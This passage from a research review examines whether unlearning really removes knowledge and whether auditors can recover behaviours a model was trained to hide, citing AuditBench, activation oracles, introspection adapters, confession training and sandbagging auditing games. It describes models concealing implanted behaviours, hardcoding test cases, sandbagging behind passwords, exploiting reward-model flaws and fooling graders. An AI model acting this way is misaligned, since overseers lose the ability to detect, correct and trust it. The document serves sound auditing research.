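The proposed method, minor component unlearning (MCU), removes the dominant directions from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning changes the minor ones instead. Xiao and colleagues tested it with Deeb and Roger's procedure on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table shows results for cybersecurity questions. The "base method" turns the outputs of certain layers away from their original values, and the "gradient filter", an earlier technique, removes common directions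 from the weight updates.

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | Forgotten questions, before relearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.1% | 57.6% | – |
| RMU | 52.8% | 28.7% | 54.6% |
| Base method | 61.8% | 27.3% | 55.8% |
| Base method + MCU | 60.4% | 26.0% | 52.0% |
| Base method + gradient filter | 65.0% | 20.2% | 37.2% |
| Base method + gradient filter + MCU | 64.7% | 25.9% | 31.6% |

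The last row shows a clear improvement on the 2024 results. The model lost almost no general knowledge, and after relearning it scored only a few points above guessing. Results on biology were slightly better, at 26.4% after relearning. Most of the improvement came from the gradient filter, and MCU did little without it. These results are also evidence against the idea that only rebuilding a network can make it forget, at least for separate facts and the amount of relearning Xiao and colleagues tried.

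Other recent work shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test. *BLADE* (2026) reports a method that withstood rephrased questions and several kinds of adversarial prompt but degraded when the researchers fine-tuned the model on the forgotten data. *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) found that a model could look robust after relearning on retained material alone, yet recover most of the forgotten content when the relearning also included forgotten examples. The model may have learned some of that content anew, so a comparison model is important.

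*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) describes models built from the start so that developers can switch off the part that stores a particular body of knowledge. With the part for Harry Potter off, a model relearned the material at nearly the same rate as one that had never seen it. A standard model relearned it almost at once after ordinary unlearning.

### From knowledge to behavior

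Overseers worry mostly about conduct, such as tampering with tests, and there is less evidence on unlearning conduct than on unlearning knowledge. In an early study of toxic language, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used direct preference optimization to make GPT-2 medium, a small older model, prefer polite continuations to toxic ones. Its average toxicity score on a set of provocative prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

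Before this training, the researchers had found vectors in the model's weights that made toxic words more likely whenever certain neurons became active. The training left these vectors almost unchanged. It made small adjustments across many layers, which together shifted the activations so that the neurons fired less often. To check this explanation, the researchers made seven of the neurons easier to activate, and toxicity returned to 0.458, which showed that the vectors still worked.

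*How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), a later study of several models, corrects part of this account. It found that lower activation of toxic neurons explained only 2.5% to 24% of the fall in toxicity, and that changes elsewhere in the models explained the rest. An auditor who watched only the toxic neurons would therefore misjudge how much a model had changed.

*RepSelect* (2026) tried unlearning on tendencies such as sycophancy, which is excessive agreement with the user. Existing methods looked about as good as the paper's new method until the relearning test, when they barely resisted relearning. The paper also found that harmful tendencies were largely suppressed in the original models, so its method had to bring them out before it could target them accurately. Skipping that step reduced the benefit by 14% to 66% on three benchmarks, including those for sycophancy and animal abuse.

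That finding matters for the order in which developers intervene. If they first train a model to stop showing or mentioning a tendency, the tendency may be harder to remove later, because they will have fewer examples of it to work from.

Relearning tests are also harder to interpret for behaviors than for facts. Deeb and Roger's method depends on unrelated facts, but an example of flattery can teach a model about flattery in general, so a model that had never flattered anyone might learn to do so from a few examples. Researchers would therefore have to compare the unlearned model with one that never had the tendency, as Lee and colleagues did with Korean, and no such model exists for a large commercial model.

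In distillation, a fresh student model copies what its teacher does, so it doesn't learn abilities that the teacher never displays. But if the teacher tampers with tests and doesn't mention it, the student will probably learn both to tamper and not to mention it.

### Whether unlearned models admit what they don't know

A model that has lost some knowledge should say so when asked. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested nine unlearning methods on hazardous biology and found that none produced models that did this reliably. After unlearning with RMU, a model asked about Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn because of heart risks, made up a description of it. After unlearning with NPO, the model produced strings of repeated symbols. Models trained to say "I don't know" did say it, but often still chose the right answer in a multiple-choice test, so the reply concealed knowledge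 they had.

The researchers also asked each question again after a refusal and counted how often the model refused both times.

| Method | Refuses at first | Refuses both times |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| RMU | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| RMU, then training to say "I don't know" | 63.4% | 26.2% |
| RMU, then ReVa | 60.9% | 45.4% |

ReVa, the paper's own method, uses the first term of RMU's objective but replaces the random direction *u* with a direction taken from the model's activations when it says that it doesn't know something. The activations on forgotten topics then resemble those for things the model doesn't know, and the model is more likely to refuse again when asked a second time. When the researchers applied ReVa after a different unlearning method, the model refused 63.0% of questions both times.

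The researchers also added "I don't know" as a fifth option in the multiple-choice test. Models treated with gradient ascent chose it often, but they chose the fifth option nearly as often when it read "I like the weather in California", so their "I don't know" answers were weak evidence of honesty. When the researchers shuffled the options, one of these models picked "I don't know" 19% of the time and the irrelevant sentence 18%, about what guessing would give.

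ReVa makes a model's answers steadier, but it probably doesn't make the model honest. It trains the model to refuse on certain topics whether or not the knowledge is gone, and RMU, the method ReVa starts from, usually leaves the knowledge in the weights. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study relearning closely. Until someone does, a ReVa model's "I don't know" is only weak evidence that it has forgotten a topic, even though it is good evidence that a developer wanted it to.

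Follow-up questions can expose some of the knowledge that remains after unlearning. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Unlearning Robustness under Multi-Turn Interaction*, Pan and Wang (2026) gave unlearned models the biology questions and, when an answer was wrong, ruled it out and asked again. A Llama model treated with NPO was then right 60% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three remaining options, although its first answers had been no better than chance. Simply asking it to reconsider raised its accuracy from 25% to 48%. After the same treatment, asking Zephyr, another model, to reconsider had little or no effect, but ruling out its first answer still revealed the knowledge.

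These models may have had a bias toward one letter regardless of the question, like the bias toward the fifth option in Gu and colleagues' test. If so, ruling out that letter would let their remaining knowledge determine the answer.

RMU did much better, with the Llama model right only 37% of the time once its first answer was ruled out. But when told that an answer was wrong, the model changed it in just 18% of cases, while the original model almost always did. Pan and Wang suspect that the model had become rigid and still had the knowledge. The earlier relearning results support this, since ten unrelated examples restored more of the knowledge after RMU than after NPO. An auditor who relied on follow-up questions would have wrongly ranked RMU above NPO.

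Unlearned material can also appear in a model's written reasoning when its answers show no sign of it. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries*, show that this isn't enough to prove the weights still hold the knowledge. They taught a reasoning model facts about 60 invented authors, then applied unlearning only to its answers. Given the first few words of a distinctive phrase about an author, the model completed it in 60% of its answers and in 83% of its reasoning.

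They then replaced the reasoning with a short neutral opening, leaving the weights alone. The answer rate fell to 37%. In a repeat with a different random seed, the same replacement gave a rate of 100%. A measure that changes this much with the surrounding text can't by itself show what the weights contain. In a second model, the reasoning seemed almost free of the phrases only because the model had stopped marking where its reasoning ended, so the software counted all the text as part of the answer.

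### Losing the internal evidence too

Deeper interventions can remove evidence that an overseer would have used. Łucki and colleagues tried to read the answers to the biology questions from the model's intermediate layers. Accuracy at the best layer was 66.2% in the original model and 31.8%, close to guessing, after unlearning with RMU, although the knowledge was still easy to recover. An overseer who trusted this readout would have concluded that the model had forgotten. Refusal training, the shallower method, left the answers more readable from these layers, so in this respect the model was easier to oversee.

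RMU scrambles activations by design, so a readout that depends on those activations was bound to become less accurate. More generally, training a model against an internal detector risks leaving the behavior in place but making the detector miss it.

Unlearning that does remove knowledge carries another risk. Xiao and colleagues warn that someone could use it to hide where a model came from or to remove information needed to hold its developer accountable. For example, a developer could remove what a model had learned about an incident before investigators question the model. Keeping the original weights would limit the loss of information. It would also let auditors compare the activations of the original and unlearned models, as Łucki and colleagues did.

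### What a claim of removal has to show

A developer who says that a model no longer has some knowledge should at least report a relearning test on facts that the retraining couldn't have taught. The developer should also retrain the original model in the same way and report its score for comparison, along with the score for guessing. The test should cover more than one training setting, because Deeb and Roger tested a method designed to resist fine-tuning and recovered the knowledge after a wider search over settings. They suggest that developers state whether they mean to remove information or only make it harder to reach, and release their models so that others can check.

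If outsiders can only send a model prompts, hiding the knowledge well may be enough, but the developer needs to show that rephrased and repeated questions don't bring it out. Hiding offers little protection in an open-weight model, because anyone can retrain it to recover the knowledge. In both cases, an auditor who wants to know what the model contains needs to test whether retraining brings the knowledge back.

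The loss of general ability varies widely. RMU lowered MMLU scores by one point in Łucki and colleagues' comparison and by about twelve in Xiao and colleagues', where it was also easy to reverse, so a large loss does not show that the knowledge is gone. The best combination in the 2026 results lost less than half a point. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a further stage of training after RMU and also reports less recovery, with a small loss of retained knowledge and general ability. Distillation takes more computing power, and in the UNDO experiment it also lost nearly five points.

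A single average can miss damage that nobody thought to measure. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for it. One language model compares answers from before and after an intervention and describes a difference in plain words. Another tests that description by using it to tell which version wrote answers it hasn't seen. When the researchers secretly gave a model one of 36 personality traits, the method identified the trait in every run, even from prompts about other subjects. Developers could use this method after unlearning to check whether the model had also become less willing to answer questions about itself.

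## Whether auditors can recover a suppressed report

Training a model not to report a behavior hinders an auditor little if the auditor can get the same information from the model another way. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this directly in *AuditBench*. They made 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B with hidden behaviors, trained them not to admit to those behaviors, and measured how often an AI investigator still identified each model's hidden behavior.

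### Fifty-six models trained not to confess

The models share 14 behaviors. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in almost every conversation. Others appear only in particular circumstances. One is giving Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally. Another is responding to an impossible problem with code that passes only the given test cases and presenting it as a complete solution.

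Sheshadri and colleagues implanted each behavior in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations showing the behavior mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 invented documents describing tests in which the model had shown the behavior. Only the models trained on documents had therefore read descriptions of their own behavior.

To train the models not to confess, the researchers used an automated questioner to draw out confessions and another model to rewrite the replies without them. The weaker training fine-tuned the models on the rewritten replies. The stronger training, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), also used the original confessions as examples of what to avoid. Both included demonstrations of the hidden behavior to preserve it, so the benchmark can't show whether suppressing confessions would by itself have weakened the behavior.

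Sheshadri and colleagues report how often the models confessed with no such training and after the stronger kind. If a model confesses to each question with probability *c*, and the questions are independent, the chance of at least one confession in *n* questions is

1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

This reaches 95% when *n* is at least log 0.05 / log(1 − *c*).

| Model learned the behavior from | Confession rate, untrained → stronger training | Questions needed for a 95% chance of one confession |
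|---|---|---|
| Documents | about 51% → 2% | 5 → 149 |
| Demonstrations | about 9% → 1% | 32 → 299 |

An automated auditor can easily ask 299 questions, but the calculation is optimistic because the rates are averages over 14 models. If two models confessed 14% of the time and the other twelve never did, the average would still be 2%, but no number of questions would get a confession from those twelve.

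Asking more questions also makes a false confession more likely. Suppose a model with nothing to hide confesses in 0.5% of its answers. Over 149 questions, it would have a 53% chance of confessing at least once, so a single confession would be weak evidence that a model is hiding something. This is a realistic worry, because researchers have seen the ordinary Llama 70B model confess to hidden goals it doesn't have.

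### How often the investigator succeeded

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It could always chat with the model under investigation, and in most runs it had one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted up to ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues tried 13 tool sets, running each 16 times on every model.

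Three of the tools change what the model is asked to write. Text completion has it continue raw text outside the chat format. User sampling has it write the user's next message instead of its own reply. Prefilling has it continue a reply whose opening words the investigator has chosen. Each tool also had a "scaffolded" version, in which another model generated up to 100 varied inputs at a time.

| Additional tool | Success across all 56 models |
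|---|---|
| Scaffolded text completion | 58.0% |
| Scaffolded user sampling | 53.2% |
| Scaffolded prefilling | 51.6% |
| None (chat only) | 35.5% |
| The same three tools without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering toward honesty | 22.3% |

Scaffolded text completion worked very well on the document-trained models, and stronger suppression reduced its success only from 86.6% to 82.6%. This is probably because the training against confession changed what these models write as an assistant in a chat, but they can still draw on the documents that taught them the behavior when they continue raw text.

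Models that had learned from demonstrations were much harder to audit. Scaffolded text completion succeeded on only about 31% of runs with them, a figure inferred from the overall averages. After the stronger training, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points, and 9 of the 12 did worse.

Chatting with the model lost little of its effectiveness. The averages imply that it succeeded about 37% of the time after the weaker training and 34% after the stronger. An investigator can discover that a model flatters people without a confession, because the model flatters the investigator too. Suppressing confessions matters more when the behavior is rare or depends on a trigger.

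Even then, a trigger can show up in output that nobody thought to suppress. Chatting with the models that praise Anthropic researchers rarely exposed them. When the investigator had these models write user messages, they invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then claimed to work for different employers and noticed the favoritism. After the weaker training, the investigator succeeded in 15 of 16 runs with the document-trained model and 14 of 16 with the other.

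An investigator can also fail to make good use of its tools and the evidence they produce. In two thirds of the runs that offered unscaffolded text completion, the investigator never used it. For the model that hardcodes test cases, one tool pointed to internal features about competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Steering models toward honesty hurt the investigation because they often admitted to misconduct they had not committed, and the investigator followed these false leads. A stronger investigator than Haiku 4.5 might avoid some of these mistakes.

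The benchmark's audit results compare weaker with stronger suppression, so they don't show how much easier the same models would have been to audit with no suppression. All the behaviors were implanted, and narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than ordinary training does. The test is also generous because it allows ten guesses and doesn't penalize wrong ones. Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in the data for the stronger training and retrained those models. The audit results come from the retrained models, but the confession rates in the table predate the correction.

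### Asking another model to read the activations

An auditor can also bypass the model's own words. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained copies of a model to answer questions about its activations. The question contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the researchers add an activation vector *v* from the model under investigation to the oracle's own activation *h*:

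*h′* = *h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v* / ‖*v*‖

Dividing *v* by its length and multiplying by the length of *h* gives it a suitable size, whichever layer it came from. The oracle then answers a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" It was trained on about a million examples, in which it answered questions about system prompts, classified texts, or predicted the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations.

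None of those examples came from a fine-tuned model, but the oracles could still extract secrets from models trained to keep them. In one test, models gave hints about a secret word but never said it. An oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. In another test, models followed hidden instructions and denied doing so. An oracle succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method of that kind.

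On AuditBench, activation oracles were among the best tools that use a model's internals. One document-trained model expresses skepticism about AI regulation, but only when discussing specific legislation. After the weaker training against confession, the investigator identified this behavior in 14 of 16 runs with an oracle and 1 of 16 without. But as a group, the internal tools raised average success only for document-trained models after the weaker training, from 40.2% to 46.9%. After the stronger training, they lowered it by 3.5 points for document-trained models and 3.8 for the others. It's not clear whether the stronger training made the activations less informative or the investigator wasted more time on noisy descriptions.

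An oracle can also learn not to report what a model withholds. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* compares oracles on models that give hints about a secret word without saying it. An oracle trained on the original model named the secret word 94% of the time. The rate fell to 71% for an oracle trained on a model with a different secret, and to 35% for one trained on a model with the same secret. A probe could still detect the word inside this last oracle, so the oracle received the information but failed to put it into words.

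One plausible explanation is that the secret word was present in all of that oracle's training data, whatever the question, so it never helped the oracle answer. An oracle trained on an earlier version of the suspicious model may be a safer choice for an auditor than one trained on the suspicious model itself.

### Training a model to describe its own behavior

Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, go back to the model's own reports. An introspection adapter is a small set of additional weights that makes a fine-tuned model describe what its fine-tuning taught it. The method has five steps:

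1. Fine-tune hundreds of copies of a base model *M*, each with a different known behavior. One copy adds errors when asked to correct spelling, for example, and another always chooses the cheapest home. The change to the weights of copy *i* is Δᵢ.
2. For each copy, write general questions about unusual habits, with first-person answers that describe its behavior.
3. Train a single adapter *A* on all the copies together, keeping each Δᵢ fixed.
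4. Use the adapter on copies held back from step 3, have another model score the descriptions for accuracy, and apply direct preference optimization to favor the accurate ones.
5. Add the finished adapter to a new fine-tuned model and ask it similar questions.

Step 3 minimizes the loss

*L*(*A*) = −average of log *P*(*y* | *x*), computed with the weights *M* + Δᵢ + *A*

where *x* is a question and *y* is the correct description of copy *i*.

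The loss trains the adapter to use information from each copy. Suppose there are 600 equally common behaviors, and treat each description as a single choice. An adapter that ignored Δᵢ could do no better than assign each description a probability of 1/600, for a loss of log 600 ≈ 6.4. To get a lower loss, the adapter has to base its answers on what Δᵢ changed in the copy.

With the adapter, the AuditBench investigator succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. Shenoy and colleagues' result comes from an earlier version of the benchmark, however, and the best existing tool reaches 58.0% in the corrected version, so the adapter's lead may be smaller now. The adapter also described the hidden behavior correctly at least some of the time in 50 of the 56 models. Half of the models had learned from demonstrations, and these were the hardest to audit. At least 22 of those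 28 must be among the 50, so most of them evidently still contained information about their behavior that an adapter could be trained to express.

Other tests produced partial reports. With the adapter, seven of nine models trained to answer encrypted harmful requests revealed at least once that they would comply, but none mentioned the encryption. Another model had learned to exploit dozens of supposed flaws in reward models and to conceal this. It reported 16 of 52 habits with the adapter and 2 without, but never identified the goal that connected them. In a similar model, natural language autoencoders were better at revealing the goal than the individual habits.

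The adapter has more trouble with behaviors already present in the base model. Shenoy and colleagues tested two AuditBench behaviors and found that the model described them in 22% and 26% of answers when they were added after the adapter was trained, but in 8% and 10% when the base model had them all along. Even these rates are useful, because neither model had ever admitted to its behavior without the adapter. But many of the behaviors reported on a base model are false and come from the adapter's training examples. This seriously limits a developer who wants to audit a new model from scratch, since unwanted behavior may have emerged at any stage and the developer may have no clean version to start from.

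Shenoy and colleagues think the adapter brings out knowledge the models already have. In Qwen3-14B, adding one constant vector at a single layer more than doubled the rate of correct descriptions, much as a constant vector improved Gemma's reports of injected concepts. Larger models also benefited more. With the adapter, the rate of correct descriptions of new behaviors rose from 37.7% in a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters to 77.3% in one with 14 billion, while without it the rate stayed below 10% at every size.

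### Training for honesty in general

Introspection adapters need hundreds of models with known behaviors. Self-report fine-tuning, the method in *Spilling the Beans*, needs only a few hundred simple questions because it teaches a model to admit factual errors and relies on that honesty spreading to other subjects.

The researchers tested this fine-tuning on GPT-4.1 in four long tasks. In one, the model tutored a user while secretly trying to obtain the user's email address. The system prompt gave the model this hidden goal and told it to keep it confidential. Before the fine-tuning, the model always denied having a hidden goal. Afterwards, when asked directly, it reported whether it had one with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means that it admitted every hidden goal and invented none. It also revealed between 28% and 100% of the goal's details, depending on the task. The training changed the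 model's reports but not how successfully it pursued the hidden goals.

The results depend heavily on how the model is trained. A model trained only to admit errors that someone else had written for it revealed none of the details. The admissions also had to match what the model believed. On hard questions that it consistently got wrong, training it to judge its answers by the facts mostly eliminated the benefit. This suggests that the training strengthens the connection between what the model believes and what it reports, rather than just teaching it to say it was wrong.

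The fine-tuned model also became less obedient to its system prompt, following it over a conflicting user instruction 61% of the time, down from 72%. Since the system prompt had told the model to keep the secret, some of its confessions may reflect weaker obedience, although the researchers doubt this was the main cause. The hidden goals were also written in the prompt, where the model could read them. A goal that exists only in the weights may be much harder to report.

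OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) tests a different way of protecting a report. A version of GPT-5 Thinking finishes its task and is then asked for a confession, which lists the instructions the answer should have followed and whether it followed them. The model receives a separate reward based only on the confession's honesty, and nothing in the confession affects the reward for the task. A model that cheated can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

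*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might not also cheat in its confession. Suppose the model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward on average. Denying the cheating in its confession might also work half the time. But if the model confesses honestly, it can point to the exact line where it cheated, which a grader can easily check. If this convinces the grader more than half the time, an honest confession earns more reward on average than a denial.

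An experiment supported this argument. The model had to write sentences of exactly 12 and 18 words, and a grader that was bad at counting scored both the answer and the confession. The model learned to put false word counts in brackets after its sentences, and the grader became worse at spotting failures. But the confessions became more accurate under the same grader, and the model eventually admitted nearly all of its failures.

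Across tests designed to provoke misbehavior, the model misbehaved without confessing in 4.4% of cases. In the earlier notation, this rate is *p*(1 − *q*), which depends on both how often the model misbehaves and how often it confesses. If it misbehaved in half of the cases, it would have left 8.8% of its misbehavior unconfessed. OpenAI attributes most of the unconfessed cases to confusion, for example because the instructions were ambiguous or the model had not noticed its mistake.

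An updated version of the training seemed to make confessions worse in a test for deliberate underperformance. The model often admitted that it had submitted wrong answers, but not that it had done so to avoid a rule against deploying high-scoring models. Barak and colleagues also point out that a model may confess honestly to what it is asked about and never mention a problem nobody thought to ask about. Written reasoning can reveal such problems without anyone asking.

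These experiments show that developers can keep a model's reports honest in one channel while training puts pressure on another. They are weaker evidence about whether auditors can recover a report that training has already suppressed, because OpenAI did not first teach the model to hide what it later confessed.

### Hidden abilities

A model that sandbags deliberately underperforms, hiding an ability instead of a habit. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team at UK AISI and its partner organizations hide sandbagging models and another try to find them. The hiding team prepared five models. Two performed worse on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and the other three were harmless but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives.

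The auditors first spent 160 hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and probing activations. They classified only one of the five models correctly, missing a sandbagger and wrongly accusing all three harmless models. A probe for deception pointed to one sandbagger, but the distracting habits also set it off, so the auditors had trouble trusting it. They then had 80 more hours, in which they could also train the models, and classified two correctly, while guessing would have got two or three right.

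Training was much better at restoring the hidden abilities than at showing which models had them. Fine-tuning on a single correct answer to a test question always brought a sandbagging model back to full performance, so the ability must have been there already. But the same training sometimes improved the harmless models too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Training on correct answers from other tests did not help. An auditor would therefore need at least one example of good performance on the task where the model is underperforming.

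An auditor who only wants to know how dangerous a model is may not need to know whether it was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers train the model on correct answers to remove any sandbagging, then measure what it can do. This approach doesn't help an auditor who wants to know whether the model was trying to deceive its developers.

Self-reports did slightly better at identifying the sandbagging models. With an introspection adapter, the two sandbagging models made claims resembling sandbagging in 33.0% of responses, compared with 15.8% for AuditBench models that weren't sandbagging, so one such claim has a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The claims also didn't describe what these particular models were doing. The hiding team had trained the models directly to underperform, so the models may never have represented underperforming as a strategy, which would leave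 little for a self-report to express.

### When an audit erases what it is looking for

Fine-tuning a model to confess can also change the behavior it is supposed to confess to. In 2026, researchers tested this on a Llama 3.3 70B model trained to follow encoded instructions hidden in the user's message and to deny doing so. It followed them 81% of the time and admitted it less than 1% of the time.

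Self-report fine-tuning then raised the confession rate to 59% when a hidden instruction was present. But the model now followed the instruction only 8% of the time, so most of these confessions were to something it had not done. It also confessed in 28% of cases with no hidden instruction. A confession was therefore about twice as likely with an instruction as without one, which makes it weak evidence even that an instruction was present.

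Fine-tuning on just 500 examples of ordinary chat reduced obedience to the hidden instructions from 82% to 8%, so honesty training was not the specific cause of the drop. Similarly, in a small test, a model that had learned flattery from documents flattered users in 22 of 25 conversations before self-report fine-tuning and in none afterwards. The four confessions it made after the fine-tuning were all false.

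Many model organisms seem to be this fragile, perhaps because the odd habit added by training has no use in later training and soon disappears. When the researchers instead gave a model a false belief about a real person, ordinary chat training eroded it more slowly, from 77% to 29%. Deeb and Roger's unlearning results also suggest that a behavior from a commercial model's original training might be more durable still. Tests on fragile models could therefore overstate how well a method recovers reports, or how destructive it would be in practice.

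The objection applies less to *Spilling the Beans*, which put the hidden goals in the prompt and checked that the model still pursued them. It also matters less when a report is specific. An introspection adapter that was not trained on a given AuditBench behavior is unlikely to describe it correctly by chance, so a correct description is informative even if the adapted copy no longer shows the behavior.

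Auditors can guard against the problem by changing only a copy of the model, then using the copy's confession as a lead and looking for the behavior in the original. This works for a confession such as "I praise people from Anthropic", which suggests an obvious test, but not for a vague admission of having hidden goals, which gives auditors nothing to check.

### Suppression in released models

Some open models already hide information because of how their developers trained them. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often refuse to answer questions about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, or answer them falsely. The models occasionally answer correctly, so they must have at least some of the suppressed knowledge.

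The researchers wrote 90 questions whose answers contained more than 1,500 known facts, then asked each question ten times. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking's responses included 26% of the facts. After the model was fine-tuned on honest answers about unrelated subjects, its responses included 73%. The training contained none of the facts, as in Deeb and Roger's relearning test, so it could only have brought out information already in the weights.

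Several of the methods probably work by disrupting the suppression, not by making the model more honest. Fine-tuning on ordinary chat also increased truthful answers, as did filling the prompt with earlier conversations, even when they had nothing to do with honesty. Disrupting the concealment is what an auditor wants when the model is hiding knowledge. But if the model is hiding a behavior it learned in the same way as the concealment, disrupting the concealment may also destroy the behavior, as happened with the encoded instructions.

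Text completion worked here, as it did for document-trained models on AuditBench. The model continued a raw transcript in which an "Unbiased AI" was about to answer after a censored one. This also worked on larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3.5-397B, and did not require access to their weights. Having the model write the user's message did worse than asking normally, although the scaffolded version of the same idea was among the best tools on AuditBench. No method removed all the false answers.

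The censored models were also good at recognizing their own falsehoods when the researchers presented the answers as another model's work, and judged them nearly as well as an uncensored model did. But when they asked Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to confess to inaccuracies in its own previous answer, it confessed more often after truthful answers than after false ones. An auditor who believed those confessions would have done worse at identifying false answers than one who ignored them.

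These results are encouraging because nobody created the suppression for a test. But the suppressed answers were facts about the world, which the auditors could look up. Casademunt and colleagues also chose questions that the models sometimes answered truthfully, which probably made recovery easier. An auditor looking for an unknown behavior has no list of correct answers and may not know what to ask about.

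### What recovery requires

How much an auditor can recover depends partly on access. In an earlier auditing game, described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a Claude model to do whatever it believed reward models rate highly. The model sometimes admitted this when asked, so they trained it not to. Of the four auditing teams, the three with access to the model and its training data discovered the goal, while the fourth, which could only send the model prompts, did not. The successful teams found the goal through the few training documents that described the supposed flaws in reward models. Training a model not to admit its goal doesn't change these documents, but an auditor who doesn't work for the developer will rarely see them.

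Auditors can use activation oracles and introspection adapters only if they have the model's weights or the developer is willing to run these tools for them. Text completion requires neither, but it requires a service that lets users send raw text outside the chat format.

Most methods also need known examples. Shenoy and colleagues built hundreds of models to train their adapter, and the sandbagging auditors needed a correct answer to the right test. Self-report fine-tuning needs only simple factual questions, and OpenAI's confession training needs no record of which answers broke the rules. But researchers have shown that the last two methods work mainly where the model could see its instructions or look back at what it had just done.

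Finally, auditors can recover a report only if the model represents its own behavior in a form that training or another tool can put into words. Training on documents that describe the behavior makes this likely, because the model learns the description. Training on demonstrations makes it less certain, and a model trained to imitate a weaker one may represent only how the weaker model would answer. An auditor would have to find such a model's behavior by watching for it. An outsider who can only chat with a model is in the same position, and on AuditBench, auditors with only that access succeeded in about a third of runs, mostly with behaviors that the models displayed openly.
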